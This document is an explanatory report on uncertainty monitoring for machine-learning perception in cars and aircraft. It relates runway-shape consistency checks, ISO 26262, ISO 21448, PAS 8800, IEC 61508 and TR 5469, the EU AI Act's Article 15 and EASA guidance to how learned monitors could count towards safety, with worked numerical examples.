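Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the known shape of the runway to check a network's predictions. The network finds points such as the runway's corners in the camera image and gives a standard deviation for each. Software calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these points, works out where the points should appear from there, and measures the mismatch. Four corners provide eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two pieces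 of information for the check. Satellite navigation receivers use the same principle to detect a faulty satellite.

The test divides each mismatch r by the network's standard deviation σ and adds up the squares:

s = Σ (r/σ)²

If the errors follow the bell curves that the network predicts, s exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time with four corners. A mismatch of 6 pixels contributes 36 to s when σ is 1 pixel, so the system rejects the output. The same mismatch contributes only 1 when σ is 6 pixels, but the large σ already marks the corner as unreliable for the navigation software. Overconfidence therefore makes an inconsistent corner easier to detect with this test, whereas an ordinary uncertainty monitor would miss it. But the test cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the mismatch is small, and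 the aircraft needs another source, such as GPS, to detect that it is lined up with the wrong runway.

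## What do road-vehicle and functional-safety standards require?

A developer who wants an uncertainty monitor to count towards a car's safety has to fit it into the industry's standards. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in the weights or a line of code that swaps two colour channels. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a woman carrying a reflective board. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI.

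IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general counterpart of ISO 26262. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as a basic standard for all kinds of industry. ISO and IEC added a technical report on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). For cars, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example from BSI, the British standards body, that applies PAS 8800 to a stop-sign detector.

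These documents are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. A company that claims conformity with a standard must meet every requirement worded with "shall", but it can depart from the guidance and examples. China, however, released a mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

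| Document | Subject | Force for a company that adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Requirements |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies in road vehicles | Requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Both, for AI in road vehicles | General requirements and much guidance |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Malfunctions of safety systems in any industry | Requirements |
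| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in such safety systems | Information only |
| BSI stop-sign case (2025) | One use of PAS 8800 | Example only |

### Integrity levels in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, developers start by identifying hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. They rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries (S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (E1 to E4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (C1 to C3). A table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

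Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian in town. The injury may be fatal (S3), the situation is common (E4), and nobody in the car can step in (C3), so the level is D. If the situation were rare (E2), the level would be B.

A safety requirement's level applies to every component that has to fulfil the requirement. If the car depends on an uncertainty monitor to prevent this accident, developers have to build the monitor to level D, which affects how they specify, write, review and test its software.

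ISO 26262 also lets developers divide a requirement between two components. Two components at level B can together satisfy a level D requirement, or one can meet level D alone, with no level required of the other. The second option suits the Simplex design, in which a simple, conventional controller can take over from a learned one. Engineers can build the conventional controller to level D, which nobody yet knows how to do for a large neural network.

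Any such division requires the components to be sufficiently independent. Monte Carlo dropout can hardly qualify as a separate component, and even a deep ensemble may not, since its members usually share their training data.

### Error detection and handling in software

ISO 26262 gives examples of software mechanisms for detecting errors and for responding to them. Uncertainty estimation is not among them, but several of the examples have close counterparts in neural networks.

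| Mechanism in ISO 26262 | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|
| **Detection** | |
| Range checks on inputs and outputs | Limits on the values that pass between layers |
| Plausibility checks, for example against a reference model or another signal | Comparing predicted runway corners with the runway's known shape |
| Detection of data errors | Check bits on stored weights |
| Monitoring of program execution by a separate element | A watchdog that confirms each pass has finished on time |
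| Diverse redundancy | Another type of sensor with its own software |
| Control of access violations | Protection of the memory that holds the weights |
| **Handling** | |
| Deactivation to reach a safe state | Withholding an X-ray result |
| Recovery, for example by repetition | Reloading the weights and processing the frame again |
| Graceful degradation | Driving slowly on radar alone |
| Redundancy, identical or diverse | Voting among processors |
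| Correcting codes for data | Error-correcting memory |
| Management of access permissions | Preventing other programs from changing the weights |

An uncertainty monitor fits best as a plausibility check. An ordinary plausibility check compares an output with something the developer knows, such as a pedestrian's top running speed, but the network's uncertainty estimate has no such outside reference. Only testing can show whether it works as a check, and the test results may not hold in new conditions.

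### Hardware diagnostic targets

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults. They are requirements at levels C and D and recommendations at level B.

| Target | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| Hardware failures that violate a safety goal, per hour | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁸ |

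The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot cause a dangerous failure on its own, either because the fault is harmless or because a safety mechanism catches it. Suppose a memory chip develops 500 faults per billion hours, all of them dangerous, and a monitor catches 90%. The metric is then 90%, which is enough for level B only, and 50 dangerous faults per billion hours remain, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

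The result changes if only 4% of faults are dangerous. The chip then has 20 dangerous faults per billion hours and a metric of 96% without a monitor. With the monitor, two remain, the metric is 99.6%, and the chip meets both targets for level D. A developer therefore needs good evidence about both the monitor and the share of faults that are dangerous. TR 5469 suggests injecting faults into individual weights to measure what fraction lead to safe behaviour.

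The 4% is near the upper end of what Qutub and colleagues measured for bit flips in weights, but they counted changes on one image at a time. A flipped bit stays in the weight while the car passes through thousands of scenes, so the share of flips that eventually cause harm is probably larger.

Uncertainty estimates are hard to credit under this metric because a damaged weight can leave the dropout spread unchanged. Range limits and supervising networks are easier to credit, but their detection rates depend on the network, the number format and the images. Error-correcting memory is easier still to credit because it works the same way whatever the network computes.

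The latent-fault metric covers faults that do no harm on their own but disable a safeguard without anyone noticing. The monitor can have such a fault, for example if a stuck random number generator makes all dropout passes identical. A start-up test on stored images could count towards this metric.

A safety mechanism also has to act within what ISO 26262 calls the fault-tolerant time interval, the time before a fault can cause an accident. Neither metric penalises false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would score 100% on the first. But false alarms can cause needless braking, which is also a hazard, and developers have to rate it and give it its own integrity level.

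### Functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448

Users of ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as low sun on a reflective surface, in which a limit of the system leads to dangerous behaviour. They try to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to find unknown ones. They also set a criterion for acceptable risk and a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without a given type of event. The standard has no integrity levels or diagnostic percentages.

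An uncertainty monitor fits more naturally here. If a detector misses pedestrians in fog during tests, developers can add a monitor that detects the fog and slows the car, then repeat the tests to measure the improvement. The monitor can also help keep the car within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for.

Crediting a monitor with reducing risk is much harder to justify for unknown scenarios than for known ones. Jin and colleagues' dropout classifier flagged nearly all unseen digits but little of the data from an unseen chiller fault. Similarly, a high detection rate in fog is weak evidence that a monitor will react to a reflective board.

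Validation targets can also require a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of driving without the event. The calculation assumes a constant rate and test conditions that match real use. It applies to the complete system, including its monitor and fallback, and a later change to the threshold could invalidate the evidence.

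### IEC 61508 and TR 5469

IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a safety function that operates continuously, SIL 3 allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten. The standard's 2010 software part advises against using AI to correct faults above SIL 1. TR 5469 notes that this recommendation is under review and that some other safety standards forbid AI outright.

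TR 5469 does not lower the level of safety for a system that contains AI. It classifies the AI by how the system uses it and by how far existing standards can cover it. For a learned uncertainty monitor, three usage levels are relevant:

- **A1:** The AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. A learned monitor that brakes the car by itself would probably belong here.
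- **A2:** The AI is part of such a system but cannot make its decisions, as when it only performs diagnosis.
- **C:** The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. This level includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical.

The more a developer relies on the monitor, the harder the monitor is to place at level C. TR 5469 also notes that the assessment of a diagnostic function can change with the function's importance to safety. At all three levels, TR 5469 allows learning only during development, so it does not cover a monitor that keeps adjusting its weights on the road.

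The other part of the classification has three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no set of methods is yet known to reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

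TR 5469 lists Bayesian neural networks as a way to derive uncertainty explicitly, and dropout, ensembles and softmax as ways to approximate it. It warns that confidence needs careful calibration and that classifiers often "fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". A developer should consider which faults a monitor detects, how those faults become visible in operation, how well different monitors perform, and what the system does after an alarm.

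The monitor may use AI or conventional methods, but if it uses AI, the developer has to consider how independent it is of the main system. TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. An ordinary deep ensemble has little of this diversity. If a safety argument depends on redundant networks, the developer should also use tests and simulation to look for common-cause failures.

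An annex explains how each software technique in IEC 61508 could apply to AI. For graceful degradation, it suggests reducing the system's function when the certainty of an output falls, which is what an uncertainty monitor with a fallback does. But the annex covers only Class I elements, and a deep network probably is not one. A developer can use the entry as a design idea, but citing it would not show that a deep network's uncertainty estimates are good enough for the purpose.

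### What PAS 8800 adds

PAS 8800 requires developers to build an assurance argument for each project, supported by evidence about their own system. It does not set a detection rate or an uncertainty threshold. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and is changing too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk.

ISO sells the full text for 227 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the introduction and the contents list, so the public can see the subjects of most clauses but not their wording. Several headings bear on uncertainty monitors:

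| Clause | Subject in the contents list | Possible use for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5.2 | Refined safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" | Deciding which uncertainties need a requirement |
| 9.5.5 | Metrics, measurements and threshold design | Choosing the alarm threshold |
| 10.5 and Annex G | Examples of architectural and development measures | Placing a monitor and fallback in the design |
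| 14.6.2 | Technical safety measures during operation | Responding to alarms on the road |

The right-hand column is an inference from the headings. "Uncertainty" in clause 9.5.2 could mean a number that a network outputs or gaps in what the developers know about the road environment. Annex G is about 15 pages long, but ISO marks it as informative, so it contains no requirements. None of the headings shows that PAS 8800 recommends dropout or any other particular method.

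According to the introduction, the guidance applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI used "as a safety mechanism" to protect other parts of a car. If a car relies on a learned monitor to check its detector, the monitor therefore needs its own safety requirements.

Hawkins publicly restates many of PAS 8800's requirements. Developers must trace each refined safety requirement to a problem it addresses and assign requirements to the AI components. Every component test must have a pass or fail criterion. Developers must also set requirements for datasets and analyse how gaps in the data could lead to violations of safety requirements.

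Under these rules, a learned monitor would need a more specific requirement than "detect uncertain images". For example, it might have to flag, within 50 milliseconds, at least 90% of the frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian less than 40 metres away, and at most 1% of the frames the detector gets right. These numbers are invented, and real ones would have to follow from the hazard and the fallback. The developer would then need a test set with enough missed pedestrians to measure how often the monitor flags them, and a separate analysis of the monitor's own failures.

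### The stop-sign case

Hawkins's example concerns a self-driving vehicle whose camera feeds an object detector. It deals only with functional insufficiencies and assumes that the developers handle hardware faults and faults in the computing platform elsewhere. At vehicle level, the starting point is a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins leaves unspecified. The case derives three requirements for the detector:

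- It must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 180 frames of the sign, and the detector may miss nine of them. A later component combines the frames and checks whether there is enough evidence to stop, so scattered misses do little harm.

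Misses are more serious when they cluster on particular signs. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs, and the detector finds 95 in every frame but never finds the other five, which are partly hidden by branches. It has detected stop signs in 95% of frames, yet the car may drive past five signs without stopping. Developers also need to know how errors are distributed over signs to connect the frame requirement to the limit on missed signs.

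A similar problem affects false detections. An error rate of 1% per frame would produce a false detection about every three seconds. If the car stopped only after three detections in a row, and errors were independent across frames, it would stop by mistake about once every nine hours. In practice, an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may cause false detections in many consecutive frames.

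Hawkins then translates the three requirements into one that developers can use in training. The detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and bounding-box accuracy. It must maintain this score over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and sign damage. Developers still have to show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy all three original requirements.

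Like AUROC, mean average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a detector can meet a mean average precision requirement with badly calibrated confidence. If that confidence also determines when the car slows down, calibration needs a separate requirement.

### Where an uncertainty monitor would enter

The design already includes a pre-processing step that may reject images before they reach the detector if they are too dark or noisy, or show signs of camera damage such as dead pixels. Rejecting an image could trigger a safe state in the wider system. These criteria concern image quality, so a sharp, well-lit picture of an unfamiliar sign would pass.

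An uncertainty monitor could add a second check on images that pass the first. This might help here because the vehicle is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The developers removed signs that do not apply in Britain, but the data still lack British signs that do not appear on German roads. A distance-aware monitor might flag such a sign as unfamiliar, but if the detector misses the sign, it produces no box and its output may contain nothing to flag.

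The monitor could also pass its estimate to the component that combines frames. An uncertain detection would then count for less, and the car could slow down while it gathers more evidence. The combining component can use other information too, such as whether a map shows a stop sign at the car's GPS position.

During verification, the developers added artificial haze to images to represent fog, and the selected model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that such a finding might lead to a limit on the fog in which the vehicle may operate. The vehicle would then need to recognise when fog exceeds the limit. An uncertainty wrapper that includes visibility as a factor could do this, if developers test it in real fog as well as artificial haze.

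A monitor affects whether the detector meets its original requirements. Suppose the detector finds the sign in 96% of frames and the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of those detections. The system has a usable detection in about 91% of frames (0.96 × 0.95) and misses the 95% target. If the developer left rejected frames out of the calculation, the system could pass by rejecting every difficult frame. The requirement must therefore state how to count rejected frames and what the vehicle does during them.

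The case follows one pass through a process that Hawkins expects to be highly iterative. It shows how to connect a vehicle hazard to a measurable property of a network, but its figures of 95%, 80 metres and 0.90 are not general limits for other cars.

### New standards in late 2026

ISO (2026) listed two parts of PAS 8800 as new proposals on 10 February, one for definitions and one for general requirements. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, it abandoned the original proposal for the second part on 16 March.

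On 7 October, ISO instead registered two projects for a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers vocabulary and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements. Part 2 is meant to apply to any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for methods such as machine learning. Most of the new standards on ISO's February list have a 36-month schedule, which would put publication of these two in late 2029. The 2024 edition of PAS 8800 remains the published document.

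Outside the car industry, ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, from TR 5469. Part 1 sets out requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 1*. Part 2 will give guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI. Until ISO and IEC publish it, developers can use TR 5469 for ideas but cannot conform to TS 22440.

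More specific guidance on measurement may follow. In June 2026, an ISO group began work on the technical reports *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The Chinese broadcaster CRI reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that a separate international project under joint Chinese and American leadership aims to set numerical indicators. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, named a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours as a key measure for automated driving and said developers must divide that limit among the AI subsystems.

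Suppose perception is given a tenth of that allowance, or one incident per 100,000 hours. At 30 frames per second, a camera records about 11 billion frames in that time. A detector that is wrong on 1% of them makes more than 100 million errors. To stay within the allowance, nearly all of these errors would have to be harmless or caught by another part of the car. Developers therefore cannot turn the allowance into a requirement for a detector or its monitor until they know which errors lead to an incident and how long those errors have to last.

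## What do the EU AI Act and aviation rules require?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is law throughout the European Union, whereas the standards for cars and industrial systems bind only the companies that adopt them. The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include AI used to keep people safe in many regulated products. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the most relevant to fault tolerance. It will apply directly to products such as AI systems that read X-rays, but it affects aircraft only through separate aviation rules, which are still proposals and guidance.

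### What Article 15 says about faults

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. This wording is broad enough to cover a flipped bit, a labelling mistake and fog. Under the article, technical redundancy can provide robustness and may include backup or fail-safe plans.

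Article 15 does not mention uncertainty, confidence or calibration. A company could therefore comply without an uncertainty estimate if other measures made its system resilient enough. Adding a monitor would not prove compliance, because the company would still have to show that the monitor detects relevant errors and that the fallback works. The article sets no error rate and does not define "as resilient as possible". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

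The reference to redundancy could mislead a developer who treats it as complete instructions. Identical copies of a network share its learned mistakes, and a fail-safe plan works only where stopping is safe. The general duty of resilience covers more than any one of these measures, so a developer has to consider which faults each one handles.

Article 15 also requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It does not specify how to count inputs that a monitor rejects. A clinic could not tell from the accuracy of accepted answers alone how many images the system rejects, so a clear declaration would also give the share accepted.

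Accuracy and robustness must also stay consistent throughout the system's life. This is difficult for a monitor with a fixed threshold, which can miss more errors when conditions change, as in Weiss and Tonella's tests on corrupted images. A company that declares an accuracy figure for one hospital's scanners would therefore need to check whether it still holds when the hospital buys new ones.

For systems that continue to learn after their release, the article requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An uncertainty monitor could create such a loop if the network retrains on its own answers whenever the monitor accepts them. A confident mistake would then become a training label and make the network more confident in the same mistake.

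### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It is also law. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as certain AI systems in employment, education and critical infrastructure.
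- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that sold one unit of an X-ray reader in July 2028 could keep selling identical units afterwards. This gives companies a reason not to add an uncertainty monitor later, because doing so might bring the whole product under the high-risk rules. Whether a new monitor or threshold counts as a significant change will probably depend on how much it alters what the system does.

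### Which products Article 15 reaches

For products covered by Section A of Annex I, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product's own safety law. Section B includes EU law on civil aviation and on the approval of motor vehicles. Under the Omnibus, only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to products covered by Section B, and Article 15 is not one of them. The pedestrian detector and the aircraft landing system discussed earlier therefore do not have to meet Article 15 directly, even after August 2028.

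The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A second change is to the definition of "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A learned monitor that stops a machine when a person's position is uncertain meets the first condition. If the same software were intended only to sort images for efficiency, it might not meet the first condition, but it could still meet the second if its failure put someone in danger.

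Medical devices remain in Section A, and the National Law Review lists them among the products whose deadline the Omnibus moved. The accuracy declared under Article 15 describes the system as a whole, and the article does not require an uncertainty figure for each patient. If an AI system that reads X-rays has a declared accuracy of 95%, a radiologist looking at a blurred image of a child cannot tell from that figure whether the result is as reliable as usual. A calibrated confidence score or a prediction set could help if the company tests it separately on images of children and on blurred images.

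The Commission can limit specific high-risk duties where a product law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. A medical AI developer may therefore have some duties under medical-device law instead of the AI Act, although the Omnibus does not allow overall protection to fall.

### How the AI Act enters aviation law

The EU's main aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, lets the Commission adopt detailed rules. Article 108 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when those rules concern AI safety components. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Omnibus extended this duty to seven further articles of the aviation law.

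Having to take the requirements into account is a weaker obligation than having to apply them, so aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures, and the Commission can adapt the requirements to the sector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing that adaptation, and the table shows its main documents so far.

| Document | Published | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
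| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal | Specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques |

EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as usable but not yet definitive or detailed. Meeting them does not guarantee approval. They can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with an unusual certification question.

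EASA's 2025 proposal responds to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, and is meant to provide a framework that EASA can later extend to other parts of aviation. According to Aerospace Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal was open for comment for three months, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each field. The affected rules include those on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone traffic, according to EASA's terms of reference for this work.

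### Levels of AI and the need for a fallback

EASA sorts AI applications by the user's role. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. A landing system that shows the pilot an estimated position would be Level 1, and one that steers while the pilot supervises would be Level 2.

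The level affects what an uncertainty alarm can achieve. At Level 1, the pilot can ignore a doubtful position and use the other instruments. At Level 2, the system has already acted, so the alarm must leave the pilot enough time to take over. At Level 3, there may be nobody to alert, so the aircraft needs an automatic fallback, such as climbing away on satellite navigation.

Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be in a remote location or absent (EASA, 2026). It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. EASA calls the draft the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, but binding rules have yet to follow.

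### What EASA's guidance asks of a network

The central idea is learning assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in how a network learns. Conventional software assurance traces each line of code to a written requirement. Nobody can trace a single weight of a pedestrian detector to a requirement, so the evidence has to cover the data, the training and the finished model.

Ordinary measures of test coverage also lose their meaning for neural networks. For conventional software, engineers check whether their tests have run every part of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one input exercises all the neurons in a network. A single photograph could therefore give 100% coverage without showing how the network handles any other.

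Bezzecchi and colleagues list several of EASA's objectives. Applicants should choose suitable performance measures and test the model on independent data. They should also give quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning limits on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. The simplest kind of bound comes from counting errors on test images. If a fraction ê of n independent images is wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate is no higher than

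ê + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 images, an observed error rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.012 and the bound is about 2.2%. The bound is valid only if the images in operation come from the same conditions as the test images, so a bound computed only from images of dry runways does not apply to runways in snow.

Monitoring inputs helps to justify this assumption. For example, the operational design domain (ODD) might allow approaches in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. An input can meet these limits and still differ from the training data, perhaps because the runway has an unusual pattern of skid marks. Other instruments can check the time and visibility, but not this difference. A distance-aware method might detect it, so a system may need both checks.

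EASA also expects a network to keep its tested performance when engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer. Storing weights with fewer bits might change an uncertainty estimate, such as the spread between dropout passes, even if nearly all predictions stay the same. The developer would then have to recheck the alarm threshold on the converted model.

Monte Carlo dropout is also harder to test because its random choices can give different results for the same input. Developers can avoid this by storing a fixed set of dropout patterns and using it for every image. Twenty patterns for 10,000 units take only 25 kilobytes. Repeated tests then give the same result, although the passes within each test still differ. This does not make the uncertainty estimate more accurate.

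### Telling people how reliable an output is

For explainability, EASA asks for understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI system produces its results. It distinguishes the needs of developers from those of people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Developers may want the full spread of an ensemble's predictions, while a pilot on final approach may need only a clear signal that the position estimate is unreliable. The information also has to arrive in time to be useful.

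EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little. Uncertainty estimates can contribute to both problems. A monitor that shows 99% confidence when the network is right 90% of the time encourages too much trust, while pilots learn to ignore one that raises several false alarms on every approach. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

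The same paper gives a test for whether AI tools in organisations such as aircraft maintenance companies need formal qualification. A tool may need none if someone independently checks all its outputs, but it should be qualified if people rely on unchecked outputs for safety. Suppose a network looks for cracks in 1,000 images of aircraft parts. If an inspector examines every image, the network only provides a second opinion. If the inspector examines only the 200 images that an uncertainty monitor flags, the inspector has less work, but the tool becomes more important to safety because the company relies on the network and monitor for the other 800.

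### Uncertainty and residual risk

EASA lists the "particular sources of uncertainties" in machine learning among the main challenges for its guidance, which has chapters on safety assessment and on reducing the remaining risk. Uncertainty here includes the number a network outputs, as well as doubts about whether the data represent real flights and whether test results will hold after the model moves to the aircraft's computer. A dropout estimate may reflect some of the doubt about the data, but it cannot measure the doubt about the move to the aircraft's computer.

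The safety assessment connects these doubts to possible accidents. Suppose a landing network sometimes reports a position that is three metres off. This may not matter when the aircraft is high above a wide runway, but just before touchdown it could put a wheel on the grass. If a monitor misses some of these errors, the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or the aircraft needs another safeguard.

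Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects extra safety measures to address the residual risk when nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic. A conventional check against satellite navigation could be one such measure, because it does not depend on the network's weights or images.

### The EASA–Daedalean studies

EASA developed some of these ideas with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. Their first study, in 2020, used a network that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera. The study examined how test results, runtime monitoring and filtering could together support a safety assessment. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) continued the work with a camera system that detects other aircraft. Neither study imposes requirements.

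The first study introduced a W-shaped development process, which EASA later adopted. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. The W adds steps specific to learning, in which engineers manage the data, plan the training, train the model and verify the result. They then convert the model for the aircraft's computer, verify it again and check that they used the data correctly throughout.

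According to Cima and colleagues, no performance guarantee holds on new data unless the inputs match the expected distribution, which is why out-of-distribution detection is so prominent in the safety assessment. If a traffic detector finds 98% of aircraft in tests over farmland, that rate may not hold over a city, where an aircraft may appear against thousands of windows. An input monitor can warn that the 98% rate may no longer apply, but it cannot provide the correct one.

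They also warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control the process carefully. If a developer tries 20 models on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best, a valid bound for that model needs ln(20/δ) in place of ln(1/δ) in the formula above, which raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The same problem arises with alarm thresholds, so a developer should choose the threshold on one dataset and measure its performance on another.

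### Feeding uncertain outputs to a tracking filter

The second study treats the network as one component of a larger system. A conventional tracking filter can combine the network's detections over time by predicting where each aircraft will appear next and correcting the prediction with the new image. As when merging camera and GPS estimates, the filter needs well-calibrated uncertainties. If the detection uncertainties are too small, the filter follows each new detection too closely, and if they are too large, it reacts slowly when a tracked aircraft turns.

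One way to validate the uncertainty estimates is to divide each error in the test data by its predicted standard deviation and square the result. These squares should average about 1. As with calibration, though, a good overall average can hide poor estimates in some conditions. If 80% of the images come from midday, with an average of 0.5, and 20% from dusk, with an average of 3, the overall average is still 1.0, although the typical error at dusk is about 1.7 times as large as predicted.

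A simple filter also assumes that errors in successive images are independent. If each has standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ, the average of n measurements has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose the network's estimate of an aircraft's direction has a standard deviation of 1 degree. Averaging estimates from ten images with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.32 degrees, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.74 degrees. At a distance of two kilometres, these correspond to errors of about 11 and 26 metres. Glare or a consistent bias in the network could cause such a correlation. A filter that treats the errors as independent would then become overconfident, even though the uncertainty of each detection was correct.

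As in the stop-sign case, combining frames helps with scattered misses but not with an object the network never detects, such as a white glider against a cloud. Cima and colleagues place the filter alongside out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation in the safety assessment because none of the three methods handles every type of error.

### The planned industry standard

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traditionally recognise standards written by industry committees in which they participate. The planned standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its title, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), begins "Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment". SAE and EUROCAE formed the joint committee for the standard in 2019, and in 2021 it published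 a statement of the problems that existing standards do not solve.

In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that the first release was scheduled for mid-2026 and cautioned that only the final published text would be official. Even then, the authorities would have to recognise it before it became an accepted way to show compliance.

The first release covers only software and hardware items at development assurance levels C and D. In aviation, level A is the most demanding and applies where a failure could be catastrophic. ISO 26262 uses the reverse order, with D the most demanding. The committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA has set a similar limit for its first approvals, which also exclude networks that learn during operation.

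This limits what a learned uncertainty monitor can do. If the monitor were the only protection against a crash, it would probably need level A and fall outside the standard. A learned monitor at level C could still reduce the number of errors while a conventional safeguard provided the essential protection. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being a small part of a larger system does not reduce the work a network's level requires.

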